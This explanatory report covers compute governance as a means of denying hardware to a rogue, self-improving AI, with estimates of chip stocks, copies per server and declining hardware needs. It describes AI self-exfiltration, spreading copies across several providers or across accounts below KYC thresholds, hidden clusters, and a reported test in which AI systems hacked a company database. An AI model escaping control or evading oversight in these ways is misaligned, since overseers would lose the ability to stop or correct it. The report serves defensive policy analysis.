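# Compute governance as a way to deny resources to a rogue self-improving AI

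## What does it mean to deny a rogue AI computing power?

Compute governance means controlling AI through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to build and run AI systems. Governments already subsidise chip factories and restrict exports of the most powerful chips, and most of this effort is aimed at rival states, careless companies and criminals. A narrower proposal would use the same tools against an AI system itself. If a system escaped human control and began improving itself, people could try to hold it back by keeping chips away from it.

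### Weights, training and the price of a running copy

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets these weights. The network processes enormous amounts of text or other data, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) estimates that the total for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. When training ends, the weights are stored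 in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, differs from running ordinary software. A text editor sits idle most of the time and works on almost any computer. A language model produces text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and for every token the chips must fetch weights from fast memory and do a huge number of multiplications with them, so a model at work is always using chip time. One chip can serve many requests at once, but its throughput is finite, and as Sastry and colleagues point out, while one actor uses some computing power, nobody else can use it. Economists call such a good rival. Model weights are not rival, because they are easy to copy, but running a thousand copies takes enough hardware for a thousand copies. The idea of denying compute to an AI rests on this difference.

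A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside anyone's control. A chatbot that deceives its user may meet the first condition, but not the second, because its operator can still switch it off. An AI that copied its own weights to hardware its developer does not control (self-exfiltration) would come close to meeting both. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues treated this as a possibility for future models, which might pursue unintended goals and spread by hacking through networks like a computer worm. In the summer of 2026 two AI systems under test hacked into a company's database, according to *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues. Unlike a worm, which runs on almost any machine it infects, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) needs AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues did not expect smartphone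 chips to be able to run the strongest models.

A self-improving AI does the research that makes it, or its successor, more capable. The hardware this takes varies widely. An AI could rewrite the software around its weights so that the same chips run more copies, run experiments to find better training methods, or train a new model from scratch. Some researchers worry about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research on software alone speeds up AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. How much compute the research itself needs is therefore a key question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI, notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to the final training runs. This could mean that an AI without chips cannot do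 much research, or that OpenAI ran so many experiments because it had the chips.

### Three places where it could be running

What people can do about a rogue AI depends a good deal on whose hardware it occupies.

A rogue AI may still be running on its developer's chips. Its operators may not know that it has stopped doing what they intend, but the machines are in a known building and someone can turn them off. Sastry and colleagues thought the risks might be greater with a model used inside the company than with a public product, because the internal model could more easily reach private code and its own weights. The developer may not own the chips, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The cloud company can also cut the power, if someone tells it about the problem.

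A rogue AI may also be running on rented or stolen chips, owned by a company that does not know an AI is using them. Renting takes money and a plausible identity, while theft takes hacking skill. Sastry and colleagues are fairly unconcerned about theft because owners can easily expel hackers once they detect the intrusion, for instance by monitoring energy and compute use. But this depends on the owners detecting it, and an AI with copies at several providers would lose only some of them with each discovery.

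The last possibility is hardware that front companies or human accomplices have secretly bought and installed at a site unknown to the authorities. No outside provider could shut it off. Most data centers are easy to spot from above, but Sastry and colleagues allow that some could sit underground or inside other industrial buildings. They add that nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. This option would presumably take an AI the longest to set up, since it needs buyers, a site and a power supply, and it would be the hardest for people to reverse.

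### Why chips rather than data or algorithms

The standard argument for making chips the point of control comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and various universities. The paper is best read as history, since much of the later debate starts from it. An AI system's technical ingredients are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is almost impossible to call back once public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is physical, and Sastry and colleagues credit it with four useful properties.

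Large clusters of chips can be detected because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. Data centers of the size that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably exceed 100 megawatts, and only around 140 of that class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can cut off access to it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Chips can also be counted, and their speed and memory can be measured. Few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, produces.

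Chip design is less concentrated than it looked in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center graphics processors at over 90%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Its estimates imply that Nvidia had supplied roughly two thirds of the total by the end of 2025, so a rule binding Nvidia alone would miss about a third of the supply. The 90% and two-thirds figures measure different markets, so they do not show that Nvidia's share fell.

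The case for compute governance applies less well to an AI that already exists than people often assume. In the best-known version of that case, Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to regulate the *development* of powerful models, partly because policing the *use* of a finished model is so hard. A single copy runs on relatively little compute, so the computers it runs on are extremely difficult to find. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties it compares, but a trained model "low" on detectability and countability. A rogue AI is a trained model, so these difficulties are the main reason to doubt that compute governance would catch one.

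Heim and colleagues raise a second difficulty. Better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute and money needed for any given capability, so acquiring it becomes harder to detect and prevent. They answer that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, as long as scaling up keeps improving models. That may reassure a government that cares about who leads, but a rogue AI becomes dangerous at some absolute level of ability, whether or not a laboratory has a better model. The defenders' lead might still help if stronger AI systems can help hunt the weaker one, but that is a separate argument from denying it chips.

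Efforts to deny computing power also fail in part. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI compute. Those smuggling networks were run by people who had years to work and eager buyers. The channels exist, but whether an AI could recruit a similar network is an open question.

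### Four controls and what they are for

Four kinds of control dominate the proposals.

- Chip tracking is a registry of who holds each AI chip, possibly with location verification, meaning technical checks that a chip is where its registered owner says it is. It addresses hardware held in secret, because whoever builds a hidden cluster must get the chips from somewhere.
- Know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige cloud providers to verify who their customers are and what they use the service for. They address rented chips and do nothing about stolen ones, since a hacker never fills in the form.
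- Data-center security is the mix of physical protection, network restrictions and access controls that keeps intruders out and weights in. It matters most while the AI still runs on its developer's chips, and it makes other owners' chips harder to steal.
- A compute cap limits the size of a training run or the number of chips held together, either by law or through chips that cannot link to many others at high speed (a design that did not exist when Heim and colleagues described it in 2024). It bears on large rentals and secret clusters where an AI might train a successor, and hardly at all on copies scattered over small machines.

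The 2024 proposals by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing to protect privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest know-your-customer checks only for direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud compute. This is sensible if the worry is a company training a giant model, but a rogue AI could spread its copies across accounts that each fall inside the exemption.

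Disagreements about these controls are often about what the controls are supposed to achieve. Heim and colleagues distinguish three things governments can do with compute: gain visibility into AI, allocate resources among projects, and enforce rules. Against a rogue AI, the corresponding aims are to detect it, slow it and stop it.

Seeing a rogue AI means knowing that it is running and where. Data-center operators already have some clues, such as how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Traffic is a clue because inference for customers tends to need it constantly, while training mostly reads data stored on site. Even a perfect registry would leave the AI with all its chips unless someone acted on it.

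Slowing a rogue AI means that it gets fewer chips, or gets them later. As a toy model, suppose that the AI's stock of compute doubles every *T* months, and that some control cuts the stock to a fraction *f* of what it would have been without changing the growth rate. The AI then reaches any given size *T* × log₂(1/*f*) months later. With a doubling time of three months, taking away half of its chips delays it by three months, and taking away 90% delays it by about ten. Even large cuts cause only modest delays when growth is fast. A control that lengthens the doubling time works better, because the delay then keeps growing.

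Stopping a rogue AI means that no copy is running and none can start again. This requires much more than pausing it, because weights in storage need no chips. Someone who switches off every running copy but misses one hard drive holding the weights has only paused the AI, and has to keep it away from suitable hardware from then on. A gap in a control shows that the control cannot stop a rogue AI by itself, but not how much time it would gain, or whether people would use that time to find the remaining copies and repair the weaknesses that let the AI out.

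### How much compute there is

Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e. These values are based on specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

On this measure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million were operating. That second number assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and use, and with a lag of two quarters it drops to about 12 million. The author put OpenAI's share of the operating stock at 10% to 15%, and the share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at 20% to 30%. Epoch AI's more careful estimates from September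 2026, for the five best-equipped frontier developers, look like this:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

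The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million, or about half if only 12 million were running. The rest ran recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller developers' language models and many other workloads. Rules that bind only the frontier developers would leave most of the world's AI chips unregulated by those rules.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, so these five companies could in principle police most of it. Compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

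All of these figures go out of date quickly. The compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total compute rose 2.6-fold in a single year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Extrapolating from the 20 million at that rate gives roughly 32 million H100e sold by the middle of 2026.

Even that understates the change for a rogue AI, as Li's title suggests. Capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that work through long tasks step by step, grew much faster than raw compute because newer chips have more and faster memory. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) puts the growth at 4.2 to 5.1 times over the year to the second quarter of 2026. It also cautions that Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered about half the calculated throughput when Epoch AI checked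 its index against a real model, Kimi K3. Still, a rogue AI needs inference capacity to run many copies of itself, and that capacity is growing faster than the H100e totals. One thousandth of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 would be 16,000, and what an AI could do with that many depends on how much hardware each copy needs.

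## How much hardware does it take to run one copy, or a million, of a frontier model?

A machine must have enough memory to hold a language model, and its speed determines how many copies it can run at once. For a model about as strong as GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, the smallest practical machine is a server with eight AI chips, which can run dozens of copies at once. A million copies would need roughly 50,000 to 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The range is wide mainly because copies that keep a lot of text in view need far more hardware than copies that don't.

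### Fitting the model into memory

A model's weights, also called its parameters, take up a predictable amount of space:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone may download it) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses it as a stand-in for frontier models because it scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, though 8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 of April 2026. Its weights fill 1,000 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it can reduce accuracy. A standard server holds eight H100s with 80 GB of fast memory each, or 640 GB in total, so the 4-bit version fits in one server and the 8-bit version doesn't.

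The weights can't take up all the memory, because a running model also needs space for its context, the text it has read and written so far in a task. The chips store some intermediate results for every token of context so that they don't have to recompute them for each new token. This store is called the KV cache (for "keys and values"). Epoch AI calculates that a context of 8,000 tokens takes about 280 MB for Kimi K2.6, or 35 KB per token. At that rate, a context of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.5 GB. The eight-chip server has 140 GB left after loading the weights, enough for about 500 contexts of 8,000 tokens or 31 of 128,000 tokens.

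Each stream of work with its own context is in effect a separate copy of the AI, but all the copies on a machine share one set of weights. Once the 500 GB of weights are loaded for the first copy, each additional copy needs only enough memory for its own cache.

Kimi K2.6, like many recent large models, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights are divided into blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of these blocks for each token, so about 32 billion of its trillion parameters are active at a time. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 64 billion operations, plus some extra to take the context into account. By that arithmetic alone, a single H100 could process about 31,000 tokens a second.

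The memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way. The next token may need different experts, and fetching them from slower memory outside the chips would take too long, so all the experts have to stay in fast memory. When the chips serve a single user, they can skip the experts they don't need and read only about 16 GB per token. Requests from many users together need nearly every expert. In Epoch AI's model, the saving is mostly gone once about 100 requests run together, and the chips then read all 500 GB at every step.

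Larger models need more chips to run even one copy. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario about AI systems taking over AI research, assumed that the leading models of early 2027 would be equivalent to 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 5 TB, which requires 63 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and context would need more. Outsiders don't know how large the leading companies' models are, but prices are a rough clue. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI guesses is close to cost, while GPT-5.5 sells for 7.5 times as much at a guessed gross margin of 50%. If both guesses are right, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run per token.

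### Many copies on one machine

Claims that huge numbers of copies could run at once are already a few years old. The essay *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that the hardware used to train a model could afterwards run "millions of instances of it". Batching, or handling many requests in the same pass through the weights, makes such numbers possible.

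Epoch AI's calculation for a GB200 NVL72 shows how much batching helps. This rack links 72 Nvidia chips and has 13.4 TB of fast memory, which the chips can read at 576 TB per second. Suppose it handles *B* requests at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

- Reading the 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack does this once per output token, so 1,000 tokens take about 869 ms however many requests run side by side. Each request adds about 0.5 ms for reading its own cache.
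- The arithmetic takes about 1 ms per request for the prompt and 0.5 ms for the answer.
- The rack can calculate for one batch while it moves data for another, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two:

time in ms ≈ max(1.5 *B*, 869 + 0.5 *B*)

With one request, the rack takes 0.87 seconds to generate 1,000 tokens, or about 1,150 tokens per second. With 869 requests at once, it takes 1.3 seconds, one and a half times as long, to generate 1,000 tokens for each, or about 670,000 tokens per second in total. Beyond that point arithmetic is the bottleneck, and adding requests slows each one down without raising total output.

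Epoch AI then adds speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, and arrives at 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second. Real systems are slower. The best fit to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture, has chips reaching 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, with a 5 ms delay at each step. These corrections lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. That is still an extrapolation, since even the fastest test systems were much smaller than a full rack.

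Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, 400,000 tokens per second would support about 11,000 copies. By Dean's figures, a chip of this generation has about 2.5 times the raw speed of an H100, so the rack counts as 180 H100e and each copy uses about a sixtieth of an H100e. The minimum hardware for running even one copy, eight H100s, is about 500 times larger. Confusing the two figures can therefore cause an error of about that size in either direction. A rogue AI needs a full server to run at all, but once it has one, its next copies need almost no extra hardware.

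The 11,000 figure is for short prompts, and AI agents usually process much longer ones. Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents send about 25,000 tokens per request on average, and that some sessions reach several hundred thousand. It estimates that the 48,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell generation sold by the end of 2025 (the GB200 and its successor, the GB300) could together produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. If each copy generates 35 tokens per second, one rack could run about 12,000, 3,600 or 300 copies, respectively. The computation needed grows faster than the length of the prompt because the model has to compare each token with all the tokens before it.

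The last of these numbers is probably too low for a real agent. Epoch AI assumes that each request's whole prompt is processed from scratch, whereas agents mostly reread text that is already in the cache. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. Reusing the cache saves most of the arithmetic, but the cache has to stay in memory. After loading Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 contexts of 128,000 tokens, which limits how many long-context agents it can run at once, however fast its chips are. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes servers whose arithmetic units and memory connections are both partly idle because the memory is full and no more requests fit.

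Across medium and long contexts, Blackwell chips can run somewhere between 2 and 20 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6 per H100e. Older chips do worse than their H100e rating implies, because the rating is based only on arithmetic speed. By the figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, one GB300 can run eight times as many agents with 262,000 tokens of cached context as an H200 (an H100 with more memory). In mid-2026 Blackwell chips made up half of the world's AI compute but 73% of its capacity for running such agents, so they were about 2.7 times as useful per H100e for running them as all other chips. An AI with old chips would therefore run fewer copies than one with the same number of H100e in new chips.

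An operator can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Dean gives an example of 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, equal to 100,000 H100e in arithmetic, running the 10-trillion-parameter model. With one instance of the model on each chip and as many requests as fit, the system runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second. With each instance spread over ten chips and given only ten requests, it runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls by a factor of about 15. A rogue AI might accept that loss for work that must be done in sequence, such as a break-in that must finish before someone notices, and prefer many slow copies for work that it can split up.

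### From tokens to human workers

The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work gets done. A more useful unit is the human-equivalent, the amount of running AI that does as much work as one full-time human worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), estimates human-equivalents for GPT-5 in three steps.

Denain and colleagues first estimate OpenAI's hardware at 1.1 million H100e in 2025, with 44% of it, or 480,000 H100e, running models for users. They then estimate how many tokens those 480,000 H100e produce. They assume that the chips achieve only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day, and that a GPT-5 token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. This gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they also estimate the total from message counts. ChatGPT sends perhaps 4 billion messages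 a day at about 4,000 tokens each, and traffic from other companies' software brings the total to 20 trillion tokens. Their median estimate is 19 trillion tokens a day.

The third step, converting tokens into days of human work, adds most of the uncertainty. One approach uses the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person processes about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and by this measure OpenAI's chips would match 80 million people. The other approach uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long software tasks take human experts and whether AI agents can complete them. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. By this measure, the same chips would match 2.4 to 24 million people.

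Other sources suggest other exchange rates. In 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, the writer assumes that a digital worker produces 100 tokens per second throughout the working day. Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch mentions reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Counting all of that as one day's work is harsh on the AI, but it gives a pessimistic end to the scale. Here is what each assumption does to the same 19 trillion tokens a day:

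| Basis for a human workday | Tokens per workday | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low end | 800,000 | 24 million |
| 100 tokens per second for eight hours | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| METR's tasks, high end | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Apple engineer's allowance, spent on Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 760,000 |

The hardware is the same in every row, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100. Denain and colleagues combine their two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. They also mention an older method, which divides the available compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips equal only about 100,000 brains. This method seems the weakest, since nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, and there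 is no reason an AI should need the same number for the same work.

Seven million workers on 480,000 H100e is about 15 per H100e. The 01.me estimate is 15 workers on an eight-chip server, or about two per chip, but it assumes that they work 40 hours a week and that half the capacity is reserved for peaks in customer demand. A rogue AI has no customers and could run the server at full capacity all week. The server would then do 8.4 times as much work, or about 16 human-equivalents per chip. Both estimates are rough, so the close match with Denain and colleagues is partly luck, but it suggests that 15 is a reasonable middle value.

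These workers can only do what the AI can do. Denain and colleagues stress that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025, because GPT-5 failed at many tasks however much compute it used. For a rogue AI, the conversion makes sense only for skills it has, such as writing code, because extra copies hardly help with skills it lacks.

*AI 2027* describes a system without such gaps. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company will have about 15 million H100e and use 6% of them, roughly a million, to run its AI researchers. The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, while its detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, about 40% as much output. Either way, each copy would do a year of human thinking in one to two weeks.

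Dean's table implies about 22 trillion tokens a day, not far from the 19 trillion that Denain and colleagues attribute to OpenAI in 2025 on half the hardware. Their range of exchange rates would convert Dean's total to between 2.8 million and 93 million human-equivalents. The forecast sounds more extreme mostly because it describes fast, brilliant researchers. It also assumes special inference chips, which the company was supposed to design with the help of AI, and a model that shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while becoming far more capable. A rogue AI running on ordinary Nvidia chips could not count on either.

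### What a given number of chips would run

The table below applies these ratios to four amounts of hardware. It assumes that each H100e runs 2 to 20 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, each at 35 tokens per second. The human-equivalents scale down the estimate by Denain and colleagues, including its 90% interval, and assume that the chips run day and night. The power figures use 0.7 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100e. The low end comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, which puts the power needs of 15 million H100e at over 10 gigawatts. The high end comes from Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, which Epoch AI lists at about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity. The last column gives each amount's share of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025.

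| H100e | Copies | Human-equivalents: middle (90% interval) | Power | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15–160 | 120 (7–5,000) | 6–13 kW | 0.00005% |
| 1,000 | 2,000–20,000 | 15,000 (800–600,000) | 0.7–1.6 MW | 0.006% |
| 10,000 | 20,000–200,000 | 150,000 (8,000–6 million) | 7–16 MW | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 2–20 million | 15 million (800,000–600 million) | 0.7–1.6 GW | 6% |

The first row is a single server, which doesn't need a data center and draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. With actual H100s, its 140 GB of free memory would hold 31 long contexts or 160 medium ones, so the table's range is about right even though its ratios come from newer chips. The fourth row is more hardware than Meta's frontier developers had at the end of 2025, and an AI could hardly assemble it without taking over a large part of some company's fleet.

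For a model as expensive to run as GPT-5.5 appears to be, the same hardware should run about a quarter as many copies. Running even one copy would also take more hardware, perhaps several servers linked by fast connections, which are harder to get than single machines. But the hardware needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, so a table for a Kimi-sized model in 2026 will overstate what the same ability requires a year or two later.

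A more recent estimate is based on memory instead of tokens. In an October 2026 report listed under Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li calculates that the fast memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time, or billions with efficient open models. If the world has 100 million H100e by then, as Dean forecast, that is 0.3 to 1.7 frontier agents per H100e. This is below the range in the table, as one would expect for larger models with long contexts. Because efficient models allow so many more agents, the choice of model can matter more than the number of chips. An AI short of hardware could use a small model for routine work and a large one for the hard parts.

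How many copies would be dangerous depends on what they are doing. For AI research, one point of comparison is the combined staff of the frontier AI companies, which Denain and colleagues put at around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. At 15 human-equivalents per H100e, matching that workforce would take about 700 H100e, or 0.004% of the world's operating stock. Using the ends of their interval, it would take between 16 and 12,000 H100e, which is still under 0.1% of the stock. But the 700 H100e would cover only the copies' thinking, while the 10,000 people also have millions of chips on which to test their ideas.

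## How fast is the hardware needed for a given capability shrinking?

Reaching a fixed level of ability takes less hardware every year, probably several times less. Hardware here means the compute to train a model, the memory to hold it, and the compute it uses to finish a task, which shrink at different speeds. A rogue AI that already has its weights depends mostly on memory and compute per task, while most published estimates are about training.

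Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that training compute, memory and running cost don't always fall together. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and beat it on benchmarks. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and its 30 billion parameters take up less than half the memory of the older model's 72 billion. But it cost more to run, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at about the same cost per token.

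### What each technique saves

Developers have several ways to save hardware, and each affects the three quantities differently.

| Technique | Compute to train | Memory to hold the model | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (fewer bits per weight) | Little change | Falls | Falls somewhat |
| Sparsity (using a few experts per token) | Falls | No change, or rises | Falls |
| Distillation (learning from a larger model) | Falls, once the larger model exists | Falls | Falls, unless answers get longer |
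| Better data and training methods | Falls | Falls if the developer trains a smaller model | Falls if the developer trains a smaller model |
| Longer reasoning before each answer | Falls | Falls, because a smaller model will do | Rises |

Quantization is probably the easiest of these for a rogue AI, since it can shrink the weights it already has without training a new model. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter and gives the chips less data to read for every token. But the savings soon run out, because nobody can go below one bit, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A model already stored at 4 bits can shrink at most another fourfold, and it would probably lose a lot of accuracy before that.

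Two models that Alibaba released on the same day in April 2025 allow a nearly clean comparison of the effect of sparsity. Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion. In Epoch AI's table of models small enough for a gaming computer, Qwen3-32B scores 66.8% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 44 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages about ten benchmarks. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 62% and 42. The sparse model does about a tenth of the arithmetic per token and scores a few points lower, but it needs almost the same memory.

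The same table gives a rough idea of what distillation can do. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and 26 on the broader Intelligence Index. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model of the same family and size on the outputs of its own much larger R1 model, and the result scored 62% and 41 with no added parameters. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter version, less than half the size, scored 48% and 38. A rogue AI could in principle train a smaller model on its own outputs in the same way, but it would need compute for the training, and the result would be a different and probably weaker model.

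To separate better training from better chips, Byrnes looks at GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software tuned to the chips, and 8 to better training text. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100, or slightly less than a factor of 2 per year.

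Longer reasoning shifts computation from training a model to running it. According to a commenter on the full MIRI post, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index when it could reason at length before answering and 41 when it couldn't, with the same weights. On some benchmarks, according to an article by Ho and Berg listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A rogue AI with little memory but plenty of time could benefit from longer reasoning, though it would get less work out of each chip.

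### Estimates for training

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it excludes the reasoning training that developers have added since.

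Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include these later gains. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and assumed this relation between a model's capability *C* and its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*k* is how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, where each generation used a single recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Using this value to calculate *b* for every other model showed that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability can fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

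The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models from one company. The estimate is a factor of 4 per year using only Llama 2 and 20 using only Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

The highest estimate comes from a MIRI post. For each of a dozen levels on the Intelligence Index, the post fits a trend through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls by a median factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The factors for individual levels range from 2 to 30,000, so no single one deserves much trust. The post's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

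A critic in the comments suspected that the result was driven by a few models that used a great deal of compute for their ability, such as xAI's Grok 3. The author removed Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and ran the analysis again. The median stayed at 16, and the average fell to 44. The two then forecast how much the training compute needed to match DeepSeek's September 2025 model would fall within a year. Their forecasts were close, with the author expecting a 20-fold drop and the critic about a 13-fold one. But the critic wouldn't count all of the drop as progress, and thought that part of it came from tuning newer models to the benchmarks or from moving compute out of training and into answering.

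The result of such a comparison depends heavily on which earlier model is the starting point. In Epoch AI's data on open-weight and closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scores two points higher than Kimi K2.5 but used only an estimated 11 times as much compute. The estimates for both closed models are speculative. Still, algorithms are unlikely to have become 86 times better in half a year, so most of the gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 probably comes from how much compute xAI was willing to use.

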